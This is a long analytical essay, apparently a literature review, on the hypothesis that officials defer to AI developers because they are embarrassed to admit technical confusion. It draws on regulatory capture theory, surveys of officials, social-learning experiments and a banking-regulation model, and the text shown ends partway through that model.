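# Felt technical incompetence and officials' deference to AI developers

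## The claim and the terms it uses

Governments have begun to write and enforce rules for artificial intelligence, and the officials responsible usually know less about the technology than the companies that build it. They learn much of what they know from those companies, in meetings, hearings and written submissions. They sometimes accept what they hear without testing it, and a company's view of what is feasible, dangerous or too expensive then becomes the government's view.

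When officials simply accept what an AI developer tells them, there are three competing explanations. The company may have lobbied well. The official may have known too little to see that there was anything to doubt. Or the official may have had a doubt, or stopped following the explanation, and kept quiet to avoid looking ignorant. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Disclosing meetings and limiting donations do nothing for a legislator who is too embarrassed to ask what a word means. Hiring engineers does little about a company that finances the minister's party.

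Most writing on the subject explains officials' deference by lobbying and lack of knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a typical example, argues that industry groups have more resources than the diffuse public and a greater interest in influencing legislation, and that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make the problem worse in AI. Such explanations leave out how officials feel, and the claim at issue is that they should include it.

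### Officials, developers and lobbying

An official is a person who holds public authority over AI or works directly for someone who does: a legislator, a legislator's staffer, a minister, or a regulator. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence in the United States, also counts courts as policymakers. But judges hear evidence under their own rules, so the question about embarrassment would need separate treatment for them.

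An AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many other organizations take part in AI policy, including deployers (which put a developer's model into a product), cloud companies, chip makers and trade associations. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, "Big AI", which includes Apple and the chip maker NVIDIA as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The narrower term suits a question about knowledge because a developer has information about its own models that hardly anyone outside the company has.

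Lobbying is direct contact with officials, by a company or people it pays, meant to change their decisions. Wei and colleagues place it under "advocacy", together with private meetings, public hearings and court filings. They treat donations and the movement of staff between industry and government separately, as ways of changing an official's incentives. In practice, officials often encounter persuasion and incentives together. Written comments on a proposed rule are another channel. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, point out that anyone may submit them and that most American federal agencies publish them.

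### Knowing less, feeling it and hiding it

The expertise gap is the actual difference in technical knowledge between an official and the company she oversees. Felt incompetence is her sense that she does not understand a technical matter well enough, whether or not she is right.

How incompetent an official feels may not match the size of their expertise gap. A minister who has read one popular book and thinks he has mastered the subject has a wide gap but doesn't feel incompetent. A former engineer on a committee's staff may feel hopelessly out of date while knowing more than anyone in the room except the company's own people. If only the gap mattered, the minister would be easier to mislead than the engineer. If felt incompetence matters in its own right, the engineer will accept more of what the company says than someone with her knowledge needs to.

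Concealment means hiding that one has not understood something. It can be as minor as not asking a question or as serious as approving an argument one cannot follow. Felt incompetence need not lead to concealment. An official who feels incompetent may say so and ask for a slower explanation, call a professor, or postpone the decision, and any of these might leave her less dependent on the company than a confident colleague. Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman who represented part of Silicon Valley, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that the AI Caucus in Congress was a "safe place" for lawmakers' questions, and that no question was bad or silly. Her remark illustrates the worry that elsewhere members might not want anyone to hear their questions, but it does not show how often that happens.

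### Relying on a company and deferring to it

Deference means adopting another party's judgment without testing it. An official who uses a developer's information after checking it is not deferring.

Suppose a regulator is drafting a rule to require a safety test before every new model release. A developer tells her that the test takes four months and asks for an annual test instead. She asks which steps take the most time. Then she calls a university laboratory that runs similar tests, hears that three to five months is normal, and writes the rule to require an annual test.

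In another version of the case, the regulator has the same training and draft rule, and the same developer makes the same visit. She hears the four-month figure, thanks the company and writes the annual rule.

In both cases the figure is true and the rule is the same. The regulator who called the laboratory relied on the company reasonably, because she would have written a different rule if the laboratory had said two weeks. The regulator who made no call deferred to the company, since she would have accepted an invented figure as readily as a true one.

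An official can check in this sense without knowing as much as the developer. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, an article on programmes that train staff and policymakers in Washington, describes the aim as enough technical literacy to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. This takes much less expertise than building a model.

Deference is not always a fault. An official with forty open files cannot test every number, and may sensibly leave alone a claim on which little depends. The definition does not include motive, which makes deference hard to study. The regulator who made no call may have had a minister who had already promised the company its annual test. She may not have known that a test has steps she could ask about, or she may have had only ten minutes before her next meeting. She may also have had a question ready but kept quiet because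 everyone else at the table seemed to follow. An observer with the minutes and the text of the rule could not tell which of these happened.

### Regulatory capture

Discussions of industry influence over AI usually bring up "regulatory capture", in which industry influence leads policy to serve private interests against the public interest. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state has the power to coerce, and an industry can seek four things from it: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products or encourage complementary ones, and fixed prices. In return, the industry gives the governing party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or jobs for party workers. Voters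 put up with this because any one favour costs each of them too little to be worth finding out about. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by his account had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Voters' ignorance plays a large role in Stigler's theory, but no one in government is confused, and politicians knowingly make the trade. The theory does not describe an official who gives a company what it wants because she could not follow its engineer and would not admit it.

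Stigler's conclusion went further than his evidence. He found that states where railways carried freight over longer distances allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways had pushed for tight weight limits where trucks competed with them most. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation, that thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and less reason to fear heavy trucks. They also note that he assumed a conflict between industry and public interests without establishing it, and that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in his article. Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, argues in an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, that industries have opposed new regulation too often for anyone to believe that they generally acquire it. He thinks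 the theory's lasting insight is that once regulation exists, the industry will get a hearing.

Later scholars therefore set a stricter test for capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They expect anyone who alleges capture to define the public interest in terms that evidence or argument could overturn, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Their definition covers cases in which firms weaken rules, which they call corrosive capture, as well as Stigler's cases in which firms use rules to keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, defining capture as a policy outcome that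 is against the public interest and results from industry influence.

Influence alone is not enough to show capture, because some influence does good. A developer that persuades a regulator to drop a test that measures nothing has changed policy without harming the public. Officials also need specialised information that only companies have. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, summarise the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in a complex field this dependence may make decisions seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest. The result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. A rule that suits developers is therefore weak evidence of capture, and Tran and colleagues give the same caution about AI.

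Not everyone keeps to this standard. Birhane and colleagues count 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and they state that they do not measure how far capture occurs. The count is useful for surveying tactics and how they are reported, but it does not show why a particular official gave way.

On the stricter definition, deference and capture overlap only in part. The regulator who accepted a true figure of four months deferred but was not captured. It would have been capture if the company had inflated the figure and overwhelmed her with technical detail, expecting her to be too embarrassed to ask about it, and the rule had then harmed the public. Tran and colleagues describe a related idea, information capture, in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. Cultural capture, a term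 from the study of financial regulation, is influence through shared identity, social ties or status. It is also similar, but an official can admire a company's people without hiding anything from them.

### The embarrassment hypothesis in five premises

The embarrassment hypothesis is that officials who feel technically incompetent hide it, and that hiding it makes them defer to AI developers more than lobbying and the expertise gap alone would. It has five premises, and different observations would count against each.

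1. Officials know less than developers about the technical matters they decide. The comparison is between an official and a company on a particular decision, and the official may well know far more about law, budgets or how a hospital runs. It would count against the premise if officials, together with the advisers they actually consult, did as well as company representatives on the technical questions that decisions turn on. It would also lose much of its importance if most disputes in AI policy proved to be about values, with little technical content. An official can of course feel ignorant without being so. In that case the rest of the argument might still hold, but she would need reassurance more than instruction.

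2. They feel it. People can know little and be quite unaware of it. If surveys found that officials with weak technical knowledge mostly rate their own understanding as good, the hypothesis would be in trouble, because a confident official has nothing to hide. He might still defer to developers, or defy them, but embarrassment would not be the reason.

3. Showing it is costly, so some officials hide it. The cost may be a moment's loss of face. It may also be a matter of career concerns, meaning an official's interest in how competent others judge her to be, because future posts or pay depend on it. The telling comparison is between settings. If officials ask as many basic questions in front of colleagues and cameras as they do in private or anonymously, there is little sign of concealment. A finding that colleagues and voters think no worse of people who ask would be less damaging than it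 looks, since officials act on the cost they expect and may be wrong about it.

4. Hiding it favours the developer. This is the least obvious step. An official who cannot follow an argument, and will not admit it, has several ways out that do the company no good: she can vote with her party, copy another country's rule, side with the company's critics or refuse approval. Concealment helps the developer where the developer's claim is the one on the table and silence lets it stand, or where rejecting the claim would oblige her to give reasons she does not have. If officials who hide their confusion turned down developers' requests as often as they granted them, the premise would fail, however common the hiding was.

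5. The effect adds to that of lobbying and thin staffing. Officials differ in policy capacity, the staff, time and money they have for working out policy independently, and one with no time to check a claim behaves much like one who is ashamed to. A fair test would compare officials who have the same knowledge, the same capacity and the same contact with lobbyists, and who differ in how incompetent they feel or in how exposed they are when they ask a question. If they defer equally, embarrassment explains nothing further, even if all the other premises are true.

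Comparing only officials with equal lobbying contact could also mislead in the other direction, by removing part of the effect of embarrassment. Lobbying and embarrassment may work through each other. A company's technical pitch succeeds better with listeners who will not interrupt, and an official who hides her confusion from colleagues may take it privately to the company's lobbyist, who is glad to explain.

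## What officials know about AI, and why people hide what they do not understand

The first three premises concern what officials know about AI, how they feel about their knowledge, and whether they hide what they do not understand. Most of the evidence on the first two comes from what officials have told questionnaires and reporters. The evidence on hiding comes mainly from experiments with students and Indian villagers. These experiments are far more precise than anything available on officials, but officials may not behave as the participants did.

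### How well informed officials feel

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. When asked whether they would feel "adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI at the time, 52% of respondents across both surveys said no (the paper gives 54% elsewhere) and 30% said yes.

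So most officials felt incompetent about AI, at least in local government. The figure comes from self-ratings, not a test of knowledge. Most respondents also had little reason to study the subject, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years. And they risked little by admitting ignorance on a questionnaire. When "I don't know" was an option, many chose it, including 26% on whether AI would increase international conflicts and 20% on how it would affect inequality in their own community.

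Among these same officials, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Across both waves, 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. If 52% felt ill-informed and 64% (the figure for both waves) supported regulation, then at least 16% did both, and the real share is probably a good deal higher.

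The officials mostly felt incompetent, but as a group they were not reluctant to regulate. This conflicts with the simplest version of the embarrassment hypothesis, in which feeling incompetent makes officials leave AI to the companies. But a person can favour regulation without technical knowledge, out of distrust of large companies or worry about jobs. Technical knowledge becomes necessary later, when someone has to decide which models a rule covers, what counts as a safety test and how long a company has to run it. An official could vote for a strict law and then let developers supply all its definitions.

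Hatz and colleagues did not ask about choices of that kind. Their regressions also did not include how informed each official felt, so they do not show whether officials who felt ill-informed supported regulation more or less than others did. The researchers warn that their results may not hold for state or federal officials, who deal with developers far more often than a township trustee does.

### Members of Congress who do not use AI

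The more recent evidence on national politicians comes from journalism. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they did not use AI or had rarely used it. Several hold senior positions. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, did not think he had ever used it. Maxine Waters could not remember whether she had.

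The reporters also found heavy users. Senator John Hickenlooper said he used AI for everything and could hardly believe that a colleague did not. Representative Don Beyer, who is 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. The article does not give the number of politicians approached, so "more than two dozen" cannot be converted into a share of Congress. An anonymous Republican senator said the number of colleagues who use AI was "not very high".

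A legislator who has never opened a chatbot has probably missed something about what the systems can do, and she will find it harder to notice when a witness exaggerates. But using one every day teaches little about how a company trains a model or what its safety tests measure. Senator Tim Kaine argued that he did not need to use AI in order to legislate on it, because he had read a lot about it. Pallone later made a similar argument in a statement comparing AI to heroin, which people can know needs regulating without taking it. Both have a point about the case for regulation in general, but their arguments don't help much in deciding what a clause on testing should require.

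Part of the gap in experience comes from the Senate's own rules. Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT, but McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that they are not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. These rules, rather than laziness or embarrassment, may be why a senator has never watched such a tool work. If she has seen one, it was probably in a demonstration that the developer arranged.

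In the Axios interviews, politicians freely admitted on the record that they had no experience of a technology they were under pressure to regulate. Representative Rosa DeLauro went further and said she needed a "primer on AI". Their openness about ignorance, and in DeLauro's case about felt incompetence, counts against any claim that officials generally hide what they do not know about AI.

This evidence does not carry much weight, though. It is easier to say that you do not use a product than to admit, in the middle of a briefing, that you stopped following ten minutes ago. With polls turning against AI, not using it may even be popular. Politicians who were ashamed of knowing so little could also have declined to talk to Axios, so its reporting may leave them out.

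The anonymous Republican senator thought several lawmakers had a knee-jerk negative reaction to AI partly because they used it so little. If that is right, unfamiliarity sometimes turns officials against developers, and the fourth premise (that hiding confusion favours the developer) cannot simply be assumed.

### Knowing and feeling competent

The minister who had read one popular book and the engineer who felt out of date are two of four possible cases. Knowledge here means knowing enough to make a particular decision, so the same person can be in one row for one vote and in the other for a vote the next day.

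| | Feels competent | Feels incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| Knows enough for the decision | Tests claims and argues with them | May accept claims she could have tested |
| Knows too little for the decision | Sees no need to ask, and may err in the company's favour or against it | May ask for help, or may hide the difficulty |

Embarrassment can affect only the officials in the right-hand column, and teaching or reassurance may help them. Neither remedy suits an official who is confident but wrong, since he will not attend a class. A company that wants his vote can simply agree with his mistaken views.

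That last official makes concealment very hard to observe. He asks no basic questions in a hearing because he thinks he knows the answers, but the transcript would look the same if he were embarrassed and feared the reaction. An analyst who counted missing questions as evidence of embarrassment would therefore be counting overconfident politicians too, and elections may well favour people who sound sure of themselves.

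To separate actual from felt understanding, a researcher would have to test officials' knowledge and also ask them to rate their own understanding. Hatz and colleagues have only the ratings. The 30% who felt adequately informed may have been well informed, or they may have been the confident and mistaken group in the table. The 52% did not feel ready, whatever they knew, so the second premise holds for a large share of local officials.

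### Why people do not ask

Feeling ignorant gives people a reason to ask questions, but it may also discourage them from asking. In *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019) set out to measure how strong this second effect is. They first surveyed 122 villagers in Karnataka, in southern India, about how they learned of financial products, farming practices and health matters. About 95% had heard about such things from friends without asking, while 49% had asked. Most (88%) felt there was a limit to how often they could ask someone for information, and in 64% of those cases the reason was that they did not want to appear uninformed or weak.

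The researchers distinguish two motives for not asking questions. Signalling is a calculation about reputation. A person stays quiet because he expects that asking would make the listener think he is slow, which would hurt him later. Shame is a feeling about the encounter itself, and it can stop him from asking even when the listener already knows he is slow. Signalling therefore matters most when the listener is unsure of his ability, and shame when she is sure it is low.

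Their model puts both into one decision. A Seeker chooses whether to ask an Advisor a question, and his net gain from asking is

V + [φ(p₁) − φ(p₀)] + ψ(p₁)

Here V is the practical value of the advice, minus the effort of getting it. The Advisor puts the probability that he is able at p₁ if he asks and p₀ if he keeps quiet. The function φ is the value he places on her good opinion, so the bracket is the signalling term. The shame term, ψ, is how the conversation feels to him, given what she thinks of him during it. Both functions rise with her opinion of him, and ψ is zero if that opinion hasn't changed. If able people need help less often, asking lowers her estimate and makes both terms negative. He then asks only if V is large enough to outweigh them, so he doesn't ask some questions even though the advice would be worth the effort.

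Suppose a committee has 100 new members, half of them quick with technical matters and half slow. During a briefing, 10 of the quick members and 30 of the slow ones need something explained. If everyone who needs help asks for it, only 10 of the 40 who ask are quick, compared with 40 of the 60 who stay silent. A chairman who knows these proportions will lower his estimate of the chance that a member is quick from 50% to 25% if she asks, and raise it to 67% if she doesn't. She therefore looks more able if she stays silent, even when nobody in the room is unkind.

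In the experiment, which covered 70 villages and 1,247 people, a Seeker learned that in two days he could win a prize by guessing which of two boxes held it. The prize was worth more than a day's wage on average. He had some clues and could exchange them for a larger number, but only by visiting a particular person in the village, his Advisor, to collect a voucher.

In some villages, the researchers gave each Seeker a random number of clues to start with. In others, the number depended on his score on a reasoning test, so visiting the Advisor suggested a low score. Separately, they told the Advisor the Seeker's score in some villages, regardless of what the Seeker did, and kept it private in others. They then compared low-scoring Seekers who had the same number of clues and the same amount to gain.

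When needing help became a sign of low ability, the probability that a low scorer would visit his Advisor fell by 55%. This drop combines the effects of signalling and shame. In villages where chance set the number of clues, a visit revealed nothing about ability, so the effect of shame could be measured alone. There, telling the Advisor about the low score reduced visits by 65%.

Signalling appears to be the stronger motive, even though the second figure is larger. An Advisor who sees the score knows it is low, whereas one who only receives a visit lowers her estimate by about nine percentage points on average. Chandrasekhar and colleagues adjust for this difference and, under assumptions about the form of people's preferences, estimate that signalling weighs about eight times as much as shame for the same change in the Advisor's opinion.

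Signalling was the main reason for reluctance between strangers and between people of different castes. Among friends and members of the same caste, who already had firm views of each other's abilities, most of the reluctance came from shame. Within a caste, shame cut the proportion of Seekers who went to their Advisor from 20.1% to about 4%.

This may explain the candour in the Axios interviews. An 83-year-old senator whom everyone already assumes to be unfamiliar with AI reveals little by admitting it, so he has almost no signalling reason to keep quiet. He may also feel little shame, as long as his colleagues do not treat using AI as a basic skill. The model predicts more concealment from people whose technical competence is in doubt and matters to their standing, such as a newly appointed regulator or a staffer hired as a committee's technology expert.

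The two motives also call for different remedies. Signalling can keep a group from asking questions, because when few people ask, those who do stand out. If something persuades most of them to ask for a while, asking no longer reveals much about a person, and the habit may sustain itself. Shame does not tend to correct itself this way, and the researchers think reducing it takes a change in norms or preferences. Private channels help mostly with signalling, and the researchers give the example of a telephone hotline where farmers could get advice without their neighbours knowing.

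The researchers also warn that giving everyone the same information at once can backfire. Once the whole village has heard the broadcast, anyone who still needs an explanation looks unable or unwilling to learn. A legislature that briefs all its members on AI could put those who are still confused afterward in the same position.

### Reading other people's silence

In a meeting, each person's silence also affects what the others believe. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group systematically misjudge what their peers think or feel. The usual example is a lecture that nobody understands, where each student sees no hands go up and decides that he is the only one confused.

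In a 1987 study, Miller and McFarland gave participants a baffling text and the chance to ask the experimenter for clarification, which would have been useful but embarrassing. Participants tended not to ask, and they overestimated how many others would. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the field, reports that confused participants who admitted that fear of embarrassment had stopped them did not think it had stopped the others, because they assumed the others had understood the text.

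*A century of pluralistic ignorance* gives two explanations for why someone who is hiding confusion fails to suspect that others are doing the same. The first is that people overestimate how much their feelings show. A confused man thinks he looks confused, so when the people around him look calm, he concludes that they understand. The second is that even if he realises he looks as calm as everyone else, he may still assume they understand, because he feels his own fear of embarrassment directly and can only guess at theirs.

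Philosophers disagree about whether this mistake is reasonable. Bjerring and colleagues argued in 2014 that it often is, because what a person observes about the group may outweigh the thought that others are pretending as he is. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* replies that the student knows from his own case that silence can mislead, so unless he has reason to think himself unusual, he should suspend judgement about what his classmates have understood. The paper also describes a dictator whose thirty advisers all praise his plan for fear of being killed. Each adviser has reason to disregard the others' praise, because she knows they would give it whether or not they agreed.

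Looking ignorant in a hearing or an interministerial meeting is probably riskier than in a classroom and less risky than in a dictator's cabinet. The more officials have to lose by looking ignorant, the less anyone should infer from their not asking questions. An official who realizes this may still say nothing. She no longer assumes that her colleagues understood the company's engineer, but they may have, and asking the first question could still make her look ignorant.

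Under the embarrassment hypothesis, concealment could therefore do damage even if each official hides only a little. Suppose six officials hear a developer explain that a proposed safety test is unworkable, and none of them follows the explanation. Each takes the others' silence as a sign that the explanation was sound, and the company appears to have the informed agreement of all six. This example extrapolates from Miller and McFarland's study, whose participants were trying to understand a text, with no decision to make and no interested party in the room.

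### Whether asking does any harm

Some research suggests that people worry too much about how asking for advice makes them look. Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer studied how it affects a person's reputation, and two of them describe the work in Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*.

In one study, 199 students answered seven questions from an IQ test. The researchers paid half of them a dollar for each correct answer, and the other half a dollar for each point they received when a partner rated their competence from 1 to 7. Before starting, each student could send the partner a request for advice, a neutral greeting or nothing. Among students paid for correct answers, 73.5% asked for advice. Paying students to look competent instead reduced that share to 32.7%.

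In another study, 170 students did a brain teaser and then received a message from a partner, actually a computer, who was about to attempt it. The message wished them well, and half the time it also asked for advice. Students who were asked for advice rated the partner as more competent than the other students did. The researchers' explanation is that the request flatters people, who conclude that someone who thought to consult them must be fairly intelligent.

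These results differ from those of the Karnataka experiment because asking for help revealed different things. In the villages where test scores determined the clues, everyone knew that only people with low scores started with few clues, so asking for help could reveal a low score. The brain teaser was hard for everybody, so wanting advice on it was not embarrassing. Officials may therefore not embarrass themselves by asking a developer how reliable its safety tests are, which experts dispute, but still have good reason to fear asking what a "parameter" is.

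These studies tested requests for advice, such as "Do you have any advice?", which flatter the person asked. They did not test admissions of confusion, such as "I didn't understand any of that." The benefit also depended on whom the person asked. People thought better of someone who sought their own advice than of someone who went to another person, and people who knew nothing about a subject thought less of those who consulted them on it. A regulator who asks a company's engineer for guidance may well rise in the engineer's opinion, but her colleagues and any journalists present, whom she has not flattered, may be less impressed.

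The studies of advice also call for caution because questions have arisen about the data in some of Gino's papers. Her co-authors responded by setting up Many Co-Authors, a website on which they state where the data came from in the 138 papers she had written with others. The site warns that nobody has vetted their answers. This does not show that anything is wrong with the studies of advice. The Karnataka experiment, in which Gino had no part, supports the finding that people hold back. There is also some separate support for the more reassuring finding that askers look competent. In a simulated performance review by Katie Liljenquist and Adam Galinsky, business students playing managers thought better of subordinates who responded to criticism by asking for advice. The evidence is still fairly weak for telling officials that they have nothing to fear.

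Fear of how colleagues will react can keep officials quiet even if it is exaggerated. An exaggerated fear would be easier to remedy, though, because it is easier to correct a false belief about colleagues than to make colleagues kinder.

### Learning the experts' language

Laboratory studies last about an hour, but officials deal with the same specialists for years. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes longer contact with specialists. Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers who attended a summer workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy in 1984. She then spent a year at a university centre for defence technology and arms control, where she went to lectures, interviewed students and talked with civilian analysts who moved in and out of government.

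Their vocabulary struck Cohn first. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities. "Clean bombs" released more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. The MX missile was to carry ten warheads with a combined power some 250 to 400 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They called it a "damage limitation weapon", on the theory that it could destroy Soviet missiles before they were launched. Cohn calls this language "technostrategic" and argues that it affects whom people can talk to and what they can think as well as say.

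Her most useful observation is that her own thinking changed as she learned the analysts' language and became absorbed in the arguments. She had arrived wondering how these men could think as they did, and she began to wonder how she could think that way herself. This happened even though she had set out to criticise the analysts and had strong reasons to resist them.

Cohn's account only partly fits the embarrassment hypothesis. Specialised language does create occasions for concealment, because a listener who does not know the terms must either interrupt or pretend to understand. But Cohn was not hiding ignorance. Learning the terms changed her mind, and the better she understood the analysts, the more she reasoned as they did. This is closer to cultural capture, and it complicates the idea that teaching officials the vocabulary will make them independent. A regulator who learns from developers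 to describe every danger as a "capability" that a model either has or lacks may stop asking about the companies that sell the model. She may then defer to those companies more, even though she will feel more competent.

The article is limited as evidence. Cohn was a single observer with strong views about nuclear weapons, and she had no comparison group. She mostly watched analysts and students, and wrote about the politicians who relied on them only from a distance. Her account can show that immersion in a technical language may change how an intelligent critic thinks, but one person's year of observation cannot establish how often that happens to officials.

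### From students and villagers to officials

The experiments show that ordinary people will give up useful information, and sometimes money, to avoid looking incompetent. The effect is probably stronger in government. A Seeker in Karnataka risked looking incompetent to one Advisor, while a legislator at a hearing is watched by opponents and journalists and is on camera. A minister who asks a foolish question may read about it in the newspaper. The signalling term in the model should be large for people whose next post depends on their reputation.

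Other differences point the opposite way. The Seeker had to visit his Advisor himself, but a senator can keep quiet in a meeting and send an aide to find out afterwards, so she loses only time by hiding what she doesn't understand. Asking questions is also part of the job, and a member can read out a question her staff wrote without admitting ignorance. People who stand for election may also mind embarrassment less than most, or just have more practice at hiding it.

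The experiments help predict where officials are likely to conceal ignorance, but no single figure from them, such as the 55% fall in visits, should be applied to government. Concealment should be more common in public than in private, and among officials with a reputation for expertise than among those nobody expects to be experts. It should also be worse over elementary questions than over those that divide specialists. Anna Eshoo's description of the AI Caucus as a safe place for questions fits this pattern, though one remark from one member is very weak evidence.

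The experiments provide less evidence about deference. A Seeker who stayed at home had fewer clues, but he still made his own guess instead of adopting someone else's judgement. His Advisor also had no stake in which box he chose, whereas a developer has a stake in what an official decides. If an official is too embarrassed to ask a university laboratory a question, the company's claim goes unchallenged. If she is too embarrassed to ask the company itself, she may only miss hearing more of the company's view.

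## A model of a regulator who will not admit confusion

*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) presents a theoretical model of how hiding confusion could lead to deference. A regulator approves a bank's argument because she does not understand it and would look incompetent if she said so. The model contains no bribes, donations or job offers, so anything the bank gains comes from her wish to look competent. It formalizes much of the embarrassment hypothesis, though it concerns banks and does not include the feeling of embarrassment.

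### Banks that measured their own risk

The phrase in this section's title comes from the economist Martin Hellwig's *Capital Regulation after the Crisis* (2010), where it heads a short history of the rules on bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Basel Accord of 1988, an international agreement on bank supervision, required banks to hold capital worth 8% of an ordinary loan. In 1993 the committee behind it proposed similarly rigid ratios for losses from changes in market prices. The industry scorned the proposal and said that sophisticated banks already measured these risks better with their own statistical models. After this lobbying, a 1996 amendment let banks use those models to calculate how much capital they needed. A second accord in the mid-2000s let them do the same for the risk that borrowers would default.

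The average requirement was supposed to stay the same, but many institutions had equity of only 1–3% of their balance sheets while they boasted of 10% "core capital", which is measured against risk-weighted assets. Before the 2007–2009 crisis, the Swiss bank UBS had 40 billion francs of equity and a balance sheet of 1,600 billion. It then lost well over 40 billion on securities and derivatives tied to subprime mortgages.

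Hellwig himself thinks the banks' techniques so impressed regulators that they lost sight of the difference between what a bank's managers want and what the public needs. Such regulators believe the bank and have no confusion to hide, whereas the regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's model knows that she can't judge its argument. Hakenes and Schnabel present their account as an alternative to Hellwig's and say only that regulators may well have been unwilling to admit how far behind they were. Lall (2009) attributes the failure of the second accord to regulatory capture at the international level. The banks' thin capital fits all three accounts, so the crisis that inspired the model is not evidence for it.

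### Arguments as balls in an urn

The model has one bank and one regulator. The bank is either good or bad. A good bank has an 80% chance of success, and a bad one has a 20% chance. The bank knows which type it is, but the regulator knows only that half of all banks are good.

Strict regulation costs society 4.4 whatever happens. If the regulator is lenient and the bank fails, society loses 10. Leniency therefore costs 2 on average with a good bank and 8 with a bad one, and she would like to be lenient only with good banks. If g and b are the success rates of good and bad banks, R the cost of regulation and D the cost of a crisis, she should leave a bank alone when the probability that it is good is at least

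[(1 − b) − R/D] / (g − b) = (0.8 − 0.44) / 0.6 = 0.6

(The paper prints a plus sign before R/D, but only a minus sign gives its figure of 0.6.) She starts at 0.5, so she will regulate unless the bank changes her mind.

The bank gains 20 if it escapes regulation, so it looks for arguments. Hakenes and Schnabel represent these as balls in an urn. A green ball is evidence against strict regulation and a red ball is evidence for it. A good bank's urn is 80% green and a bad bank's is 20% green. Each ball could represent an academic study or a stress test, which estimates how the bank would cope with a shock. The bank pays for every draw, looks at the ball and puts it back if it does not help. The price of a draw averages 1 but varies between banks, and the regulator does not know what a given bank pays. She sees only the one ball the bank chooses to show her.

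The bank cannot repaint a ball, so all the evidence is genuine, and the bank can mislead only by choosing which balls to show. Each ball also has a complexity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely regardless of the ball's colour. Someone whose sophistication is 0.7 can see the colour of any ball with a complexity up to 0.7. If a ball is more complex than that, she can tell that the argument it represents is complex but not which side it supports.

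### What an expert regulator concludes

Suppose first that the regulator understands everything and that the bank's sophistication is 0.7. If she accepted any green ball, her estimate would rise only from 50% to about 52%, because most bad banks can find one if they keep drawing. She therefore sets a minimum complexity, k, and counts only green balls whose complexity is between k and 0.7. This makes usable green balls rarer for every bank, but it hurts bad banks more because they have few green balls to begin with.

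A bank with success rate p finds a usable ball on a given draw with probability p(0.7 − k). If each draw costs c, it should expect to spend c divided by that probability, and the search is worthwhile only if the total is less than 20. So the bank searches if

c < 20p(0.7 − k)

The model assumes an exponential distribution of prices, in which a share 1 − e^(−x) of banks face a price below x. In the paper's example k is 0.432, which leaves a range 0.268 wide. A good bank then needs about five draws on average and searches if a draw costs less than 4.29. A bad bank needs about nineteen and searches only if the price is below 1.07. As a result, 98.6% of good banks and 65.8% of bad banks come up with an argument. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a bank with an argument is good:

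(0.5 × 0.986) / (0.5 × 0.986 + 0.5 × 0.658) = 0.60

This is just enough to persuade her. If the minimum were lower, too many bad banks would get through for an argument to be convincing. A higher minimum would not last, because a bank could bring a slightly simpler argument and she would have no good reason to ignore it.

Even the expert lets two thirds of bad banks go unregulated, because the bank chooses which evidence she sees. Because each argument only just convinces her, the banks she lets through cost society 4.4 on average, exactly what regulating them would have cost. In this example, society gains nothing from her listening, and the banks' spending on arguments is wasted. Hakenes and Schnabel accept that a regulator might do best to commit in advance to hearing no arguments. They doubt that she could keep that commitment, since she will act on a convincing argument once she has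 heard it.

### Admitting confusion and hiding it

Now suppose that half the regulators are experts and the other half have a sophistication of only 0.5. The less sophisticated regulators cannot read arguments with a complexity between 0.5 and 0.7, but the bank can.

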